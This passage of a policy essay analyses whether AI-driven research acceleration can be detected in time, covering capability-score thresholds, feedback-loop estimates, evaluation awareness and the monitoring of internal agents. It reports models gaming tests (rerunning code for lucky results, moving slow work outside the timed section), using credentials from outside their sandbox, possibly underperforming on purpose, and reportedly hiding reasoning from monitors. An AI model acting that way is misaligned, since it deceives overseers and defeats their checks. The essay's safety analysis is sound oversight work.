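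A more basic weakness of the slope test is that its warning would come late, because a model's effect on research shows up only in the scores of later models. If AI doubled the pace of progress from 14 points a year to 28, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is about the size of the ECI's measurement error. By the time the change was clear, the company would probably have used the faster research process to train another model.

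### How far to trust the judgement

The slope test was inconclusive, so Anthropic relied mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview at work. The model had already beaten the best human performance on all the automated research tasks that the company once used to rule out danger, so those tasks could no longer rule it out. The official responsible for the decision judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one of the mistakes Anthropic described, the model reran identical code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement and recorded an outlier as a new best result.

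A survey of 18 Anthropic staff gave a similar result. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so.

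In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found serious problems with this kind of evidence. It thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* repeats the objection that Anthropic overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic did discuss partial automation in its April assessment of Mythos Preview, but again relied on a small survey and on judgements that outsiders couldn't verify.

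*When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that people may not be able to detect an extreme intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It says that existing benchmarks are insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and that almost all the useful information comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

### How strong the loop is

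*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. This could happen through a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and progress accelerates by itself only if that product is above 1.

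Cunningham and colleagues estimate three links.

- **From research to algorithms.** Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power is needed to train a model of a given capability. It has roughly tripled each year, as has research effort, so this link has a strength of 1.
- **From algorithms to capability.** Multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points on the ECI.
- **From capability to research.** Each extra ECI point increases effective research effort by some proportion *x*, which nobody has measured well.

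The loop sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × *x* exceeds 1, so *x* must be above about 0.15. This means a model one point better than its predecessor would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model had no clear effect on productivity and attribute the fourfold increase reported by Anthropic's staff to the newer one. Productivity therefore rises by ln(4)/16, or roughly 9%, for each point. Multiplying the unrounded figure of about 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56.

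That number corresponds to *r* in the series. If growth in people and chips alone would improve algorithms at a rate *a*, a loop with a constant strength of 0.56 would eventually raise the rate to *a*/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3*a*. AI could therefore make progress much faster without causing a runaway.

The estimate of 0.56 could easily be too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would give a strength of 0.28. But the estimate could also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency across all of AI development improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the first link, with everything else unchanged, gives a strength of about 1.18, which would mean the loop was already sustaining itself. The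 conclusion that the loop is not yet sustaining itself therefore depends on numbers that researchers still dispute by large factors.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect the strength to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two more recent findings are consistent with this. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The series gives the least comfortable warning if the strength rises steadily.

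### Growth spurts

A loop that passes 1 may not stay above it. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls from 100 units to 55, and training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient overall. A hundredfold improvement in the same process reduces the total only to 50.5 units. Until AI can also improve the other process, it can't make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts.

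Other shortages could have the same effect. Researchers may need more chips to test AI-generated ideas, and some improvements may work only on larger models. Better algorithms may also depend on better data. In America, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. Programming, mathematics and games provide quick, reliable feedback, so AI could improve rapidly at these while making slow progress in messier fields. This complicates any threshold based on general reasoning, because AI could drive the research loop with narrow skills, and get better at hacking along the way, while its average ability across many domains rose more slowly. But the distinction between narrow and broad abilities might not last, because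 an AI extremely good at improving algorithms might discover one that learns efficiently in every domain.

### What testers fail to draw out

All these estimates assume that test scores show what models can do, but scores can also depend on the harness, the software around the model. In one Anthropic test, a model has to make a program run faster. The company treats a speedup of 200 times as equivalent to eight hours of skilled human work, and 300 times as equivalent to 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a speedup of 190 times with the standard harness, just short of the eight-hour mark. With an experimental harness it reached 427 times, well past the 40-hour mark.

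Testers can also limit a model by accident. A bug in Anthropic's tests limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. The company reran the tests for Opus 4.6, and its decisions about the model did not change. Another team that tested Mythos Preview on AI research had so little time that Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Tests sometimes overstate a model's ability too. During the research tests, Mythos Preview found ways to cheat that Anthropic had not seen in these tests before, such as moving the slow part of a calculation outside the timed section. A company that missed this would have raised an alarm over an ability the model didn't have. Elicitation therefore means finding the best a model can do without cheating, and testers can't be sure they have found it.

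A larger budget also buys more attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of producing a working exploit on each attempt, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and with 500 attempts the chance is over 99%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the attacker's chances if the model keeps making the same mistake. Extra attempts are also more useful when the results are easy to check, as they are for exploits. An attacker who generated 500 designs for a pathogen would have no quick way to tell which one worked.

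A threshold should therefore specify the testing budget as well as the harness. Otherwise a company could truthfully report that a model was below the threshold while a user with a larger budget was already getting better performance from it.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a different problem because more effort from testers may not solve it. In one training run at OpenAI, it rose from 2% to 20.6%, so a test that worked on an early version of a model may be less reliable on the finished one.

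How much a model's suspicion of being tested distorts the results depends on which tests it suspects. A model might break a rule in 5% of real tasks but always behave well when it suspects a test. If it suspects 20.6% of tests at random, testers will see it break the rule in 4.0% of cases, close to the true rate. If it mainly suspects the tests that offer a chance to do something seriously wrong, testers might see no violations.

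This ambiguity affects the encouraging results for Mythos 5.2. The model used files or credentials from outside its sandbox far less often than earlier models did, but it also suspected more often that it was being tested. The improvement could therefore come from better training or from better detection of tests. The same problem could affect measurements of ability if a model did badly on purpose to avoid new restrictions. A threshold based on training compute avoids this problem but has other faults.

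Developers try to catch such behaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. In November 2026 Business Standard relayed an Axios report in which unnamed sources said that some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If this is true, one of the main tools for telling whether a model is behaving well or only pretending to is becoming less reliable. The report gave no rates, so nobody outside the companies can judge how common this is.

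### Danger before release

According to the same report, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI worry that their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some of these models are reportedly far more capable than anything the public can use. These accounts are second-hand and come without public evidence, but they concern a real weakness in thresholds that take effect at release. Withholding a model keeps customers from misusing it, but thieves could still steal it, it could still act against its developers, and the company could still use it to build a stronger one.

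Such internal use is already extensive. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in a month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious cases. Evidence of a new and subtle problem would have to pass through two layers of AI before a person saw it.

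Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI autonomy may need limits when systems help develop more capable versions of themselves. OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Neither statement specifies a level at which a company would stop using a model internally.

Regulators see even less, because an outside organisation can't calculate an ECI score for a model it doesn't know about. If internal models are three months ahead of public ones, a regulator who watches public scores is about four points behind.

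### How early the alarm would have to sound

A simple calculation shows how these delays add up. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the ECI rises by 15 points a year, slightly faster than its recent rate, and that a developer needs six months to prepare safeguards. Suppose also that a dangerous skill may run seven months ahead of the general trend, as Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview's hacking. The alarm then has to sound 13 months before general capability reaches the level normally associated with that skill:

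15 × (6 + 7)/12 = 16.25 points

GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, so the margin of about 16 points is nearly as large as the gap between them. If Astra's level were the dangerous one, the warning would have to come at a score of about 151, barely above GPT-5's.

The calculation's largest assumption, so far unjustified, is that somebody knows the dangerous level in advance. The calculation also depends on the seven-month lead, whose 90% interval of 3 to 13 months gives margins of 11 to 24 points, and on progress continuing at the same rate. If that rate doubled, six months of preparation would use up 15 points instead of 7.5, and the total margin would be about 24 points even if the skill's lead stayed the same size in points.

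The basic figure leaves out measurement error, which adds three points to the margin, and three months of secret internal use, which adds almost four. Including both brings the margin to 23. The alarm would then sound at 144, about the level of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 21 months before Astra.

### What an early alarm would cost

An alarm set at an ECI score of 151 would have gone off for many models that lacked the dangerous skill. Muse Spark and Gemini 3 Pro both score above 151, but neither completed any task on CyScenarioBench, the test of full hacking operations. If models set ECI records at the same rate as between September 2024 and June 2026, about eight record-setting models would appear in the 13 months between the alarm and the arrival of the dangerous skill, along with many others that scored above 151 without setting a record.

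If developers had to halt when the alarm went off, they would lose about a year of progress at the frontier. Some of that progress protects people, since companies have used the same models to find and repair flaws in their software. Competitors who ignored the rule would also catch up. If developers only had to run hacking tests and start building safeguards, responding would mainly take staff time and computing power. Even then, a company that had seen eight models set off the alarm without any harm might be slow to respond to the ninth.

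Testing a skill directly allows a smaller margin, because the margin no longer has to cover the possibility that the skill runs ahead of the general score. With six months for safeguards and no other delays, the margin falls from 16.25 points to 7.5. But the tests have to detect a weaker form of the skill at least six months before the dangerous form arrives. OpenAI's two cyber levels, High and Critical, barely met this condition. A developer that needed six months and started work on the day OpenAI launched its first High model would have finished two days before OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical one.
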